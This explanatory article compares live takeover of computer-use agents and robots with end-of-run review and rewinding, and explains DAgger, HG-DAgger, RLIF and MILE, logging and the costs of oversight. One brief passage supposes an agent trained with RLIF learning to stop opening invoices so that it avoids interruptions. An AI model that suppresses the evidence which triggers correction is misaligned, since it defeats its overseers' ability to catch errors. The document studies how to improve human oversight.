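# Taking over from an autonomous agent mid-task, compared with reviewing the finished run

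## What a mid-task takeover is and how it works

In a mid-task takeover, someone pauses an autonomous agent partway through a task and corrects it, or acts in its place, from the state the agent has reached. The agent usually then gets control back and continues. It may be a robot, a coding assistant or a computer-use agent, which is a program that operates a desktop through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line. The main alternative is end-of-run review, in which the agent runs to the end without interruption and someone then judges or annotates what it did. Both practices can improve the result of the current task, and both leave a record that developers can use to train a better agent.

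The choice matters more as tasks grow longer, because an early mistake can spoil more of the later steps. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work, raised the typical task from about 30 tool calls to more than 300. Roboticists faced this problem earlier, and takeover for training owes much to two of their methods: DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the robot's own behaviour leads to, and HG-DAgger, in which the expert decides when to step in.

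A *run* is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task, from start to finish. Researchers also call it a trajectory, episode or rollout. The *policy* is the trained model that chooses the agent's next action. The *overseer* is the person who watches, reviews or corrects the agent, though roboticists usually say "operator".

### One error, handled three ways

A sales office asks a computer-use agent to prepare a renewal quote for a customer. The agent has to find the current contract, copy the price, quantity and discount into a spreadsheet, write a letter and email it. The run takes 60 steps. At step 12, the agent opens the 2024 contract instead of the 2025 one listed next to it. It copies and processes the old figures in steps 13 to 28. At step 29, it opens the customer's last invoice, where the total doesn't match the spreadsheet. The agent continues anyway, emails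 the quote at step 48 and reports success at step 60.

The office is invented, but the proportions come from failures that Hu and colleagues collected from six agents. Runs in their test set average about 60 steps, and one agent opened a 2023 tax return when the task called for the one from 2024. They call the decisive mistake the *root-cause step*, the first action that turned a task that could still succeed into a failing one and that the agent never reversed. In the example this is step 12. If the agent had closed the 2024 contract at step 13 and opened the right one, step 12 would have been harmless. The *error delay* is the number of steps from the root cause to the first visible sign of the error, here 29 − 12 = 17, which is also the median in their data. The error in the example becomes visible before the final step, but in 361 of the 602 failures whose error became visible at all,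 the first evidence appeared only at the final step.

Suppose first that an overseer watches live. She sees the mismatch at step 29, pauses the agent, opens the 2025 contract, replaces the three figures and checks the new total against the invoice. Her work takes five steps, 30 to 34, which are the *correction segment*. At step 35 she returns control, which is the *handback*, and the agent writes the letter with the right numbers. If the run ends at step 65, her *intervention share*, the fraction of steps she controlled, is 5/65, or about 8%. The *takeover depth*, the number of steps the agent took between the root cause at step 12 and her takeover, is 17. If she had stepped in directly after step 12, the depth would have been 0 and she would have had no spreadsheet to repair.

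Under end-of-run review, the overseer opens the recording after step 60. He may just mark the run as failed, or he may trace the wrong total back to step 12 and write that down. Either way, the customer has the wrong quote, and the recording contains no example of the right action.

*Rewind and correct* combines elements of both. The overseer again waits for the end and finds the error at step 12, but then has the software restore the state just before that action, opens the 2025 contract himself and lets the agent continue to a new ending. One corrective click is enough because no wrong figure has reached the spreadsheet at that point, but rewinding does not unsend the email from step 48. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of how computer-use agents recover from errors, defines rewinding to step *k* the same way, as returning to the observation that preceded action *k*.

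### The parts of a takeover protocol

The *gate* is whatever decides that control changes hands. It can be the overseer, the agent itself or a monitor, which is a separate program that checks the run as it unfolds. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents in professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, compares two kinds of gate. In human-initiated takeover, an expert watches in real time and takes control on seeing a critical error, a large deviation or a potentially irreversible action. In agent-initiated assistance, the agent can use an extra action to request help, but must give the reason and the exact help it needs. A human gate works only while the person is paying attention. Agent-initiated requests depend on the agent noticing that something is wrong, which it failed to do in the sales office even with the two totals in view.

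The pause can come before or after an action. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that shows each action as a suggestion for up to five seconds. It highlights the button or field the agent is about to use, adds a short explanation, and carries out the action unless the user objects. With this preview, an overseer who rejected the click on the 2024 contract in time would have prevented the error. Without a preview, the overseer can respond only after the action has changed something.

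How early a person can respond depends on what the screen shows. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, present a Microsoft research prototype that animates upcoming browser actions and groups the agent's work under the steps of a plan. To keep the display readable, the interface folds away the actions under each completed plan step, so by step 29 of the sales example, the click that caused the trouble is probably hidden inside a folded banner. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls for intervention interfaces to provide a selective view of the automated process, a clear presentation of the possible interventions, and controls that let the user start, finish and sometimes revise an intervention quickly.

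Once the overseer has control, the correction can take several forms, which differ in how much of the work the person does:

- Advice, such as a typed message: "use the 2025 contract".
- An edited plan, for instance with a new step that checks the contract's date before any copying.
- A single action, such as the click on the right record, after which the agent resumes.
- A full demonstration, in which the overseer does a whole stretch of the task, perhaps to the end.

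Magentic-UI accepts most of these, since users can clarify, adjust upcoming steps or work directly in the agent's browser. Advice takes the overseer only a sentence, but the agent must work out which cells to change. A demonstration takes longer but leaves nothing to interpretation. Herrmann illustrates a similar range with a car that parks itself. The driver can halt it while preschoolers walk past, steer by hand for a while to keep it off the soil around a tree, or tell the system to change direction farther from the tree this once.

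All of these are temporary, which separates a takeover from an emergency stop. According to Herrmann, an intervention should preserve the system's ability to resume, and the user should be able to tell clearly that it has resumed. He also argues that intervention should stay exceptional. If people have to step in repeatedly, it makes sense to replace or reconfigure the system.

Handback takes more than pressing a button, because the agent has to continue from a state it did not produce. In CowPilot, the agent receives the whole history when it resumes, including the human's actions, so that it doesn't repeat them or work against them. Magentic-UI asks the user to tell the agent about any changes. Without this information, an agent with the old price still in its context could type it into the letter, even though the spreadsheet is now correct. Some takeovers have no handback, because the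 user finishes the job by hand. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) define an intervention event as an unbroken stretch of steps under human control, and count it as handed back only if the agent takes at least one action afterwards.

### Changing hands on a moving robot

Transferring control of a robot is an engineering problem in its own right, because the arm may be moving or holding something when the operator takes over. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of the procedure in *I3L*. Their system lets operators correct both a Franka, which is a single arm on a fixed base, and an R1 Pro, which has two arms, a torso and a mobile base.

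The operator takes over by gripping a motorised replica of the robot's arm (two replicas for the R1 Pro). While the policy is in control, the motors move the replica to match the policy's commands, so it is already in roughly the right pose when a takeover begins. When copper electrodes in the grip detect the operator's hand, the motors loosen enough for the operator to move the replica, and the robot starts to follow it. On the R1 Pro, touching either grip or using the handheld controllers gives the operator control of both arms, the grippers, the torso and the base at once, so the policy can't drive the base away while the operator is fixing a grasp.

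The two robots handle the policy's unfinished plans differently. Both policies predict a short sequence of actions and execute part of it before taking a new observation. That part is eight actions on the Franka, or about a quarter of a second, and fifteen on the R1 Pro, or about half a second. When the operator takes over, some commands may still be waiting, computed for a situation that is about to change. The Franka software discards these commands both when the operator takes over and when the operator lets go, and human commands take effect at once. The R1 Pro, which has far more moving parts, shifts linearly from the policy's command to the operator's over two seconds, so after half a second the robot follows a mixture of three quarters policy and one quarter human. This avoids a jerk, but the operator does not have full command until the shift is complete.

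The operator keeps control for a short time after contact ends, 0.5 seconds on the Franka and 0.3 seconds on the R1 Pro, so a slipping finger does not return control to the policy by accident. On both robots, the policy then makes a new plan from the corrected state instead of resuming the old one. The Franka holds still while it waits for that plan.

In the same system, the gate and the corrector can be different parties. For the two tasks that Ai and colleagues ran in simulation, a person pressed a key to interrupt the policy and later to resume it, while a scripted program with full knowledge of the simulated scene made the corrective movements.

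### Cheap pauses and final actions

Software needs no blending, because an overseer can leave a paused agent alone for an hour, provided that no web session expires and no colleague edits the same file. Earlier states can often be recovered too. ProSoftArena runs its agents in virtual machines and resets each machine from a snapshot before each task. Hu and colleagues reach a state in the middle of a run by replaying the recorded actions from the starting snapshot. This works only if the same actions always lead to the same state, so they switch off automatic updates and notifications, and they keep a replayed state only if it matches the recorded one. Physical work can't be replayed this way. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that real attempts often need human effort for resets, and that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot where its original plan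 no longer applies.

But a snapshot restores only what is inside the machine. In one failure that Hu and colleagues describe, an agent never opened the project document it was supposed to summarise, invented a work plan and a deadline, and emailed them to a colleague for approval. In another, an agent counted nine award categories where the document listed ten, and ordered nine trophies. Both errors occurred in a test environment with made-up people and shops. In a real office, restoring a snapshot would not recall the email, and cancelling the order would require the seller's cooperation.

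Software takeovers therefore have a deadline that depends little on how soon the error becomes visible. In the sales example, the overseer can still protect the customer if she pauses the agent at step 29, 35 or 47, though she may have more to repair with each step, but she can't if she waits until step 49. For this reason, designers make the agent stop before certain kinds of action, even when there is no sign of an error. Magentic-UI, for example, asks for the user's approval before high-stakes actions. Guo and colleagues found that people also sometimes stopped a web agent pre-emptively, especially to avoid mistakes they could not have undone.

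### What the log must keep

After a takeover, the run contains actions by both the agent and the overseer. If a developer later uses an unlabelled recording of it for *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, the policy would be trained to copy the click on the wrong contract as well as the overseer's repair. A usable log therefore has to record the observation at every step, along with who acted, what the agent proposed, what was executed and what triggered the takeover. For the live version of the sales example, the relevant entries might look like this.

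| Step | Who acted | Agent's proposal | Executed action | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Agent | Open 2024 contract | Open 2024 contract | None |
| 29 | Agent | Open last invoice | Open last invoice | None |
| 30 | Overseer | Start the letter | Open 2025 contract | Totals disagree |
| 31–34 | Overseer | None (agent paused) | Replace three figures, check total | Same takeover |
| 35 | Agent | Start the letter | Start the letter | Handback |

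Proposed and executed actions need separate columns because the difference between them is the correction. Step 30 pairs the action the agent intended with the one the overseer preferred in the same state. Many software agents, including CowPilot's, stop proposing actions while paused, so this comparison is available only at the start of a takeover. Ai and colleagues, however, record the observation, the executed command and the policy's proposed action at every time step, and on the Franka the policy keeps predicting while the operator corrects it. They caution that temporary commands used only to keep the arm in place don't count as predictions of what the policy would have done.

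Their log also gives each frame one of four labels: original demonstration, active intervention, autonomous execution, or the 15 frames just before a takeover. At 30 frames per second, those 15 frames cover the half second when the policy was presumably already going wrong and the operator had not yet reacted. A window measured in frames suits an error like a slipping gripper, but in the sales example it would have to reach back 17 steps to include the action that mattered.

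Recording who did what takes extra work when the overseer uses an ordinary mouse. CowPilot records clicks, typing and scrolling in the browser, but some of these events are irrelevant to the task. A language model therefore cleans the human's raw events and translates them into the types of action the agent uses. This makes the log convenient for training, but the human entries are now the model's interpretation, so a careful log would keep the raw events as well.

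The trigger, or reason for the takeover, is the entry most easily lost. An agent that asks for help can state its reason in the request, as ProSoftArena requires, but a person who grabs the mouse gives none. Guo and colleagues logged the action, the actor, a timestamp and a snapshot of the page for each step, so they had to learn the reasons from annotations and open-ended answers that participants gave after the task. People stepped in to correct errors, but also because the agent had violated a preference they had never stated, or because a page contained a captcha or an awkward menu. If the trigger isn't recorded, a developer who treats every takeover as evidence of a mistake will mislabel the last two kinds.

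### When the person looks, and where the correction starts

Descriptions of takeover and review often conflate two choices. The overseer can pay attention during the run or after it, and the correction can start at the step the agent has reached, at a selected earlier step, or at the beginning. These choices are largely independent, and the sales example can illustrate every combination.

| | Start at the step reached | Start at an earlier, chosen step | Start at the beginning |
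|---|---|---|---|
| **Look during the run** | Pause after step 29 and repair the spreadsheet | Pause after step 29, restore the state before step 12, open the right contract | Stop the run and begin again with clearer instructions |
| **Look after the run** | Correct the finished file and send a second email | Rewind to before step 12, open the right contract, let the agent continue | Run the whole task again with written feedback |

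Review that ends in a grade belongs in none of these cells, since it contains no correction.

The time at which the overseer pays attention determines whether anyone can stop the email, while the starting point of the correction largely determines which situations the resulting data cover. A correction that starts in the middle of a failed run shows what to do in a state the agent really reaches, whether the overseer was present at the time or arrived a week later. Hu and colleagues, for example, speak of an agent "taking over" at a certain depth, but they restored those states after the original runs, which nobody had interrupted. Even if takeover data trained better agents than reviewed runs, that would not by itself show that live watching was worth the trouble, because rewinding might give the same benefit. This point is weaker for robots, because someone has to put the objects back by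 hand before a correction can start from an earlier state.

Experiments seldom vary one choice and hold everything else fixed. *CUADebug* (2026) diagnoses a computer-use agent's failed runs after the fact and uses the diagnosis to guide a new attempt. Its experimental conditions differ in the source of the restart step, the format of the diagnostic prompt, and who or what supplied the diagnosis. The paper therefore treats its results as a comparison of combinations of these choices, so the effect of the exact restart step can't be isolated.

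### Error localization, workload and usefulness of the data

*Error localization* is how well a method identifies the root-cause step. The moment of a live takeover is weak evidence of where that step is. In the sales example, the takeover comes 17 steps after the mistake, and the log identifies the root cause only if the overseer also writes down what she found when she traced the wrong total. A reviewer can see the whole run, including its consequences, but has to search 60 steps. To score either of them, an experimenter needs to know which step was the root cause. Hu and colleagues have a correct value for every stage of each task, compare the failed run with those values, and have people check the resulting labels for the test set. Guo and colleagues train a model to predict the steps at which users actually intervened. A model could do this perfectly and still miss the root cause every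 time, if users always intervened 17 steps after the mistake.

*Overseer workload* is the time and effort that a method requires of the person. The person's activity while in control is easy to measure from a log. ProSoftArena reports the number of interventions and the seconds of human operation per task, and Ou and colleagues count human steps separately from interventions, since one intervention can contain several steps. Time spent watching is harder to measure and may well be the larger part of the workload. If CowPilot showed each of the agent's 60 actions for the full five seconds, the overseer would spend five minutes looking at previews to make a five-step correction. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their own robot study measures how long operators were in control but leaves out the time they spent supervising. People reviewing a finished run can at least choose when to do it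 and skip the dull parts. A low intervention share is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent needed little help or that the overseer failed to notice when it needed help.

*Usefulness of the data* is how much a policy improves when developers train it on the record. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes evaluative feedback, which rates how well the learner did, from corrective feedback, which shows it how to do better. A reviewer's "failed" is evaluative and gives a single verdict on 60 steps, most of which were fine. Takeovers and rewinds are both corrective, but they teach different things here. The live correction shows how to repair a spreadsheet full of wrong figures, while the rewound one shows which contract to open. An agent that learned only from live corrections could become good at repairing a mistake that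 it keeps making. Experimenters usually test usefulness by training on each kind of data and comparing success rates. The result can depend on what they hold equal, since a hundred corrected runs and a hundred reviewed runs may take different numbers of human hours.

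## Why a correction at the point of error should teach more, and when it should not

The theoretical case for correcting an agent mid-run rests on a weakness of behaviour cloning. A policy trained on expert demonstrations learns what experts do only in the situations they get into. Someone who prepares a renewal quote competently never has a spreadsheet full of last year's figures, so her demonstrations don't show what to do with one. An agent that opens the wrong contract is in a situation its training data doesn't cover. It is more likely to err again there, and each further error takes it further from the situations in that data. Roboticists call this *compounding error*, and they call the mismatch between the states in training and the states in use *covariate shift*.

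### The cost of drifting

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. The bound, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here *T* is the number of steps in a run. *J* is the total expected cost of a run, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so it can be thought of as the number of bad steps. *ε* is the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. Over *T* steps, the learner leaves the expert's path with a probability of at most *Tε*. After that, nothing in its training limits the damage, so up to *T* steps may be bad. Multiplying *Tε* by *T* gives *T²ε*.

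For a 60-step run with a 1% error rate, the bound allows 36 extra bad steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number of bad steps would be 0.6. At 300 steps the bound is 900, which is more than the number of steps in the run, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, but some problems come close to them. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which a learner predicts each output from the previous one. If it errs 1% of the time when the previous output is correct, their formula gives about 13 expected mistakes in 60 steps and 126 in 300.

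### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It changes the states for which the expert supplies the right action:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. The policy attempts the task and reaches states of its own.
3. For every state it reached, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken there.
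4. The developer adds these pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to the second step.

After *N* rounds the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. Optionally, the system executes the expert's choice instead of the learner's with some probability *β*, which shrinks from round to round, because the first policies blunder into states that better ones will never see. The corresponding bound is

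J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε′ + a constant

*ε′* is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected over the rounds. *u* is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add to the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Closing the 2024 contract and opening the right one takes a couple of steps. With *u* = 3 and a 1% error rate, the bound allows 1.8 extra bad steps in a run of 60 and 9 in a run of 300, plus the constant. But once the agent has emailed the quote, even a perfect expert can't undo that. If *u* grows in proportion to *T*, as it can when mistakes are irreversible, the bound is quadratic again and the advantage disappears.

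The formulas are only roughly comparable, because *ε* and *ε′* are different quantities. *ε* covers mistakes in states the expert reaches, while *ε′* includes mistakes in states the learner's own errors lead to, which may be harder to handle. If *ε′* were 5%, DAgger's figure for 60 steps would rise from 1.8 to 9. The proof also assumes that the expert can label any state, that each round supplies unlimited runs, that the number of rounds grows roughly with *uT*, and that the training loss is strongly convex, which isn't true of neural networks.

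Foster, Block and Misra (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, arguing that the quadratic penalty comes partly from how people had analysed behaviour cloning. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which is high when the policy gives a low probability to the action the expert took. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, the penalty then grows only linearly with *T*. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on that. If the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth can return unless a condition resembling a small *u* holds.

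This result removes the strongest general argument for interactive correction, but it assumes that the set of policies being considered includes the expert's. An overseer who remembers a phone call with the customer may act on something the agent can't observe, and then no policy available to the agent matches hers. Foster and colleagues also allow that interaction may help through exploration and through what a policy can represent. So the size of the benefit has to be measured in experiments.

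Some recent papers show a large benefit from training on states the learner itself reached. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares two robot policies, each trained on 26,373 labels from an automatic teacher. The policy trained only on the teacher's runs succeeded in 66.7% of attempts, while the one trained with labels on states the learner visited succeeded in 87.8%. Increasing the first policy's labels to 111,555 raised its success rate only to 78.8%.

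*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to small language models that repair software. A larger model labelled every turn and acted in the small model's place on randomly chosen turns. The trained agents resolved 27.3% and 29.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, beating the strongest alternative training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. In a variant closer to a takeover without handback, the larger model took control once and finished the run. This variant did better than imitating the larger model's own runs or learning from test results, but only about as well as the strongest alternative.

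None of this requires anyone to watch the run. In DAgger's simplest form, the expert's labels never affect the run, so the expert can supply them the next day. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a similar method that lets the learner finish each run, then asks the expert about selected states in a batch. The handover also doesn't have to happen at an error. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the system switches from the learner to an expert model at a random turn, to cover as many of the learner's states as possible. The theoretical case is for collecting expert actions in states the agent actually reaches, not specifically for catching mistakes as they happen.

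### Why HG-DAgger gives the human the wheel

The argument for live control comes from the limitations of human teachers. If a car steers itself while you turn a disconnected steering wheel to show what you would have done, you can't judge whether you turned it enough, because the car doesn't respond. If the system instead executes your choice on some time steps and the learner's on others, the car responds late and erratically. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) call this perceived actuator lag in *HG-DAgger* and point out that people adapt to it, often by overcorrecting, so the recorded labels drift away from how they would normally drive.

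HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated") therefore gives the expert uninterrupted stretches of control:

executed action = g × (human's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action)

The gate *g* is 1 when the human expert judges that the car has left the set of safe states, and 0 otherwise. When *g* is 1, the expert takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's driving goes into the training set.

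Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All three methods started with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels, then added up to 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. The DAgger condition executed the expert's choice 85% of the time in the first round and about 44% in the fifth. On the test vehicle, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The test covered only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues warn that there were too few data for firm statistical conclusions. In simulation, which allowed more testing, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. They suspected that lag was spoiling the labels, but did not measure label quality separately.

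The experiment turned a labelling procedure into the takeover protocol that many later robot systems follow. Its reasoning applies poorly to desktop work, because a spreadsheet doesn't change while a reviewer decides which cell to click, and "open the 2025 contract" is the same label whether she gives it live or a week later.

### What the timing of a takeover reveals

HG-DAgger learns from the five steps of the overseer's repair but not from the 29 steps before it. The overseer's decision not to intervene during those earlier steps, and then to intervene, may also be informative, and three later methods are designed to use it.

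Expert Intervention Learning, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treats silence as a verdict of "good enough". The policy assigns a score *Q(s, a)* to taking action *a* in state *s*, with higher scores for worse actions, and chooses the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores towards three constraints:

- *Q(s, a) ≤ B* for actions that the overseer let pass, where *B* is a fixed threshold.
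- *Q(s, a) > B* for the last few actions before a takeover.
- *Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′)* during the correction, where *a* is the human's action and *a′* is any alternative.

The first two constraints are needed because a learner that only imitates recoveries can keep making the mistakes that require them. Spencer and colleagues give a small decision problem where the learner always enters a bad state and then copies the expert's recovery perfectly. Its error on the expert's data is zero, yet the expert has to be ready to intervene every time. On a model car, their method needed 311 expert samples to take a right turn without collisions, against 223 for HG-DAgger. Learning from the timing of interventions therefore didn't make the car safe any sooner, but it did make the final policy smoother, with a jerkiness score of 0.0135 compared with 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver.

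MILE, a method described by Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, replaces the sharp threshold with a probability. In this model *Q* measures value, so higher is better:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, human's action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c)

*Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The expectation is over what the person *thinks* the robot will do, since people usually have to decide before the robot moves. The constant *c* is the effort of taking over. If *c* is 1 and the human's action is better by 3, the chance of a takeover is *Φ*(2), or 98%. If it is better by only 0.5, the chance is 31%. The more effort a takeover requires, the weaker the evidence that a person who doesn't intervene approves of the robot's action. Korkmaz and Bıyık jointly fit the policy and the person's expectations of the robot, using both the moments of takeover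 and the actions that followed. In a study with ten participants, who intervened in roughly 30–40% of cases, the model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural classifier.

RLIF, which stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, is based on the observation that people often spot a bad action more easily than they perform a good one. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, penalise the takeover itself:

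reward = −1 for the agent's last action before a takeover, and 0 for every other step

Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that avoids interruptions. The overseer can act poorly as long as her timing is good. In a simulated hopping task, overseers with about 15% of an expert's performance trained RLIF policies to a score of 108, where the reference expert scores 100. HG-DAgger reached 25. When takeovers came at random moments, the RLIF score fell to 75. On a task of rotating a pen in a robotic hand, random timing lowered the average across overseers from 78 to 35. However, Luo and colleagues' well-timed overseer was a program that compared the values of the two actions at each step and responded correctly about 95% of the time.

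The sales example shows how much these methods depend on a short delay between the mistake and the takeover. The overseer takes over after step 29, but the mistake was at step 12.

| Method | Steps that count as acceptable | Where the blame falls | Use of the repair, steps 30–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | None, since it ignores the agent's steps | Nowhere | Copied |
| Expert Intervention Learning, with the model car's 15-step window | 1–14 | 15–29 | Copied |
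| MILE | 1–29, with varying confidence | The action the overseer expects at step 30 | Copied |
| RLIF | No direct approval | 29 | Experience for reinforcement learning |

Expert Intervention Learning would label the click on the wrong contract "good enough". A window of 18 steps would include the click, but also 17 steps that may have been reasonable given the wrong document. RLIF would directly penalise opening the customer's invoice, the one action that exposed the problem. In principle, reinforcement learning can pass the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount of 1% per step, the return from step 12 is still −0.84. But the developer would need runs with the right contract for comparison, and the agent could instead learn to stop opening invoices, which would also reduce interruptions.

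### How far each kind of feedback narrows the search

If the 60-step run is only marked "failed", any of the 60 steps could be the root cause. The takeover after step 29 narrows the search to the first 29, since the error was already visible by then. If every step were equally likely to be the root cause, finding it among 60 would take log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits of information, and finding it among 29 would take 4.9. The timing of the takeover therefore supplies about one bit, as much as being told which half of the recording to search, while a reviewer who identifies step 12 as the root cause supplies all 5.9. Knowing that the median delay in the replayed computer failures was 17 steps would narrow the search from the takeover a little more, but individual delays vary.

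The takeover mainly adds corrective actions, which neither a verdict nor a bare note about step 12 supplies. Li and colleagues note that common reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the learning signal from verdicts collapses when all the attempts fail or all succeed. A correction still shows the agent a way forward on a task it always fails, where even a hundred verdicts may teach it nothing. Rewind and correct has this advantage too.

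### What watching costs

An overseer who corrects errors live must also watch the runs in which nothing goes wrong. If 100 runs last ten minutes each and 10% fail, watching them all takes 1,000 minutes, and ten corrections of five minutes each bring the total to 1,050. A reviewer who opens only the ten failed runs, plays each one at normal speed and spends the same five minutes on each correction needs 150 minutes.

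More generally, let *L* be the length of a run in minutes, *p* the share of runs that fail, *c* the time to correct a failure during the run, and *r* the time to trace and correct it afterwards. Live watching costs *L + pc* per run, and reviewing failures costs *pr*. The two are equal when

p = L / (r − c)

In the example *r* is 15 minutes, so the break-even failure rate is 10/10, or 100%. This is because watching a recording takes as long as watching the run, and the reviewer skips the successes. If errors are hard to trace afterwards and awkward to repair, so that *r* is 35 minutes, the break-even rate is 10/30, or one in three. At a 10% failure rate, review still takes 350 minutes, against 1,050 for live watching. In 1,050 minutes of review, a developer could obtain 30 corrected failures instead of ten, though the agent would have to do 300 runs to produce them. Live watching becomes competitive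 if one person can follow several agents. With four at a time and no loss of attention, the break-even rate falls from one in three to about 8%.

This calculation assumes that someone can recognise the failures without watching and that their harm is tolerable. Neither holds in the sales office, where the agent reported success and the customer received the wrong price. If checking each finished run takes *q* minutes, and each failure that live watching would have prevented does harm worth *h* minutes, then watching is cheaper when

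L < q + p(r − c + h)

With *r* at 35 and no time spent checking results, watching live is worthwhile once the harm exceeds 70 minutes per failure. If every result needs a three-minute check, that threshold drops to 40 minutes. A misquoted contract could easily do more harm than that, and a badly formatted summary probably would not. Where the harm is small, watching live is worthwhile only if it improves the training data enough to make up for the time spent watching.

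### Late takeovers, empty silences and odd states

Late takeovers weaken that justification. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. An expert who intervenes just before the crash teaches it to avoid trees at the last moment, but not to stay on the path. In the paper's simulated driving and humanoid tasks, delayed interventions were less effective training data overall than prompt ones. People also intervened late without being told to, because they did not react in time or hoped that the agent would recover. The paper proposes asking the expert roughly how late each intervention was and using the answer when assigning blame. The expert can answer after all the runs are over, which adds some end-of-run review to a live protocol.

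People also differ in how long they wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover. An experienced operator who doesn't intervene may therefore still think the robot is doing badly, but expect it to recover. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that MILE does not model this waiting, and that it assumes people can predict the robot accurately.

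An overseer's silence is also weaker evidence that an action was correct if she may not have been looking. Suppose that 5% of an agent's actions are faulty, and that an attentive overseer stops 90% of the faulty ones and none of the others. An action she lets pass then has only a 0.5% chance of being faulty. If she looks at the screen half the time, the chance is 2.8%, not much better than the original 5%. Her log looks the same in both cases unless the system also records where her attention was. A method that counts every step without an intervention as approved will learn many of the missed errors as good behaviour.

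The corrections themselves can be wrong. In *Q-OIL* (2026), where eight people supervised a simulated robot, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. Such mistakes hurt HG-DAgger most, because it copies whatever the human does, while RLIF is more vulnerable to badly timed corrections. When Spencer and colleagues used an expert that scored similar-looking states inconsistently, both their method and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

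Even accurate corrections can cover the wrong situations. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving of their HG-DAgger car to a training set made only of rescues, which contains a lot of sharp steering and little ordinary driving. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) warns that an overseer who keeps control for too long may take the system far from the states the policy would reach by itself. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) cites a related concern, that prolonged takeovers fill the data with behaviour the policy already has. In the sales office, an overseer who repairs the spreadsheet and then writes the letter and sends the email herself adds many correct steps to the log, but few of them concern anything the agent was getting wrong.

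## Robot experiments that compare ways of collecting corrections

Several robotics groups have measured how much corrections improve policies and how long people take to give them. Most of their experiments compare corrections with extra demonstrations of the whole task, since a developer could use the same time to collect either. One experiment also varies how the person finds the step to correct, which makes it the closest to a direct comparison of takeover and review.

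### Whole failed runs or two-second clips

Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues (2026), in *VR-DAgger*, taught a simulated ten-joint robot hand to put a pan on a burner, open a drawer and turn a valve. Each policy started from 50 demonstrations per task, which an operator in a virtual-reality headset gave by moving a hand that the robot copied. The researchers then added 100 samples per task in one of three ways:

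- The operator gave 100 more demonstrations.
- A supervisor watched failed runs from beginning to end, chose where to step in, and corrected the robot from there.
- Software picked three moments in each failed run and showed a two-second clip around each. The supervisor chose the clip most in need of correction and controlled the hand from that moment to the end of the run.

The researchers collected corrections in two rounds of 50 and retrained the policy after each round.

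To pick the moments, the software measures how much the policy's predictions vary. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of a neural network. Zurbrügg and colleagues leave dropout on while the policy runs and generate ten predictions at every timestep, each with a different part of the network switched off. The uncertainty score at time *t* is

u(t) = (1/D) Σ Var(d, t), summed over d = 1, …, D

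*D* is the number of coordinates in an action, and Var(*d*, *t*) is the variance of coordinate *d* across the ten predictions. Suppose an action has ten coordinates and the predictions differ in only one, with five moving the hand 0.5 units to the left and five moving it 0.5 units to the right. That coordinate has a variance of 0.25, so *u* is 0.025. If all ten predictions are identical, *u* is 0. The clips show the three timesteps with the highest scores.

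A high score means that the policy's predictions disagree, which can happen without a mistake if, for example, there are two equally good ways to grasp the pan. The predictions may also agree on something wrong. If the agent in the sales example opened the 2024 contract without hesitation, the score would be low at step 12 and might rise only at step 29, when the totals didn't match. Zurbrügg and colleagues tested whether corrections chosen this way produce a better policy. They did not label the root-cause step in each failed run, so they can't say how often a clip contained it.

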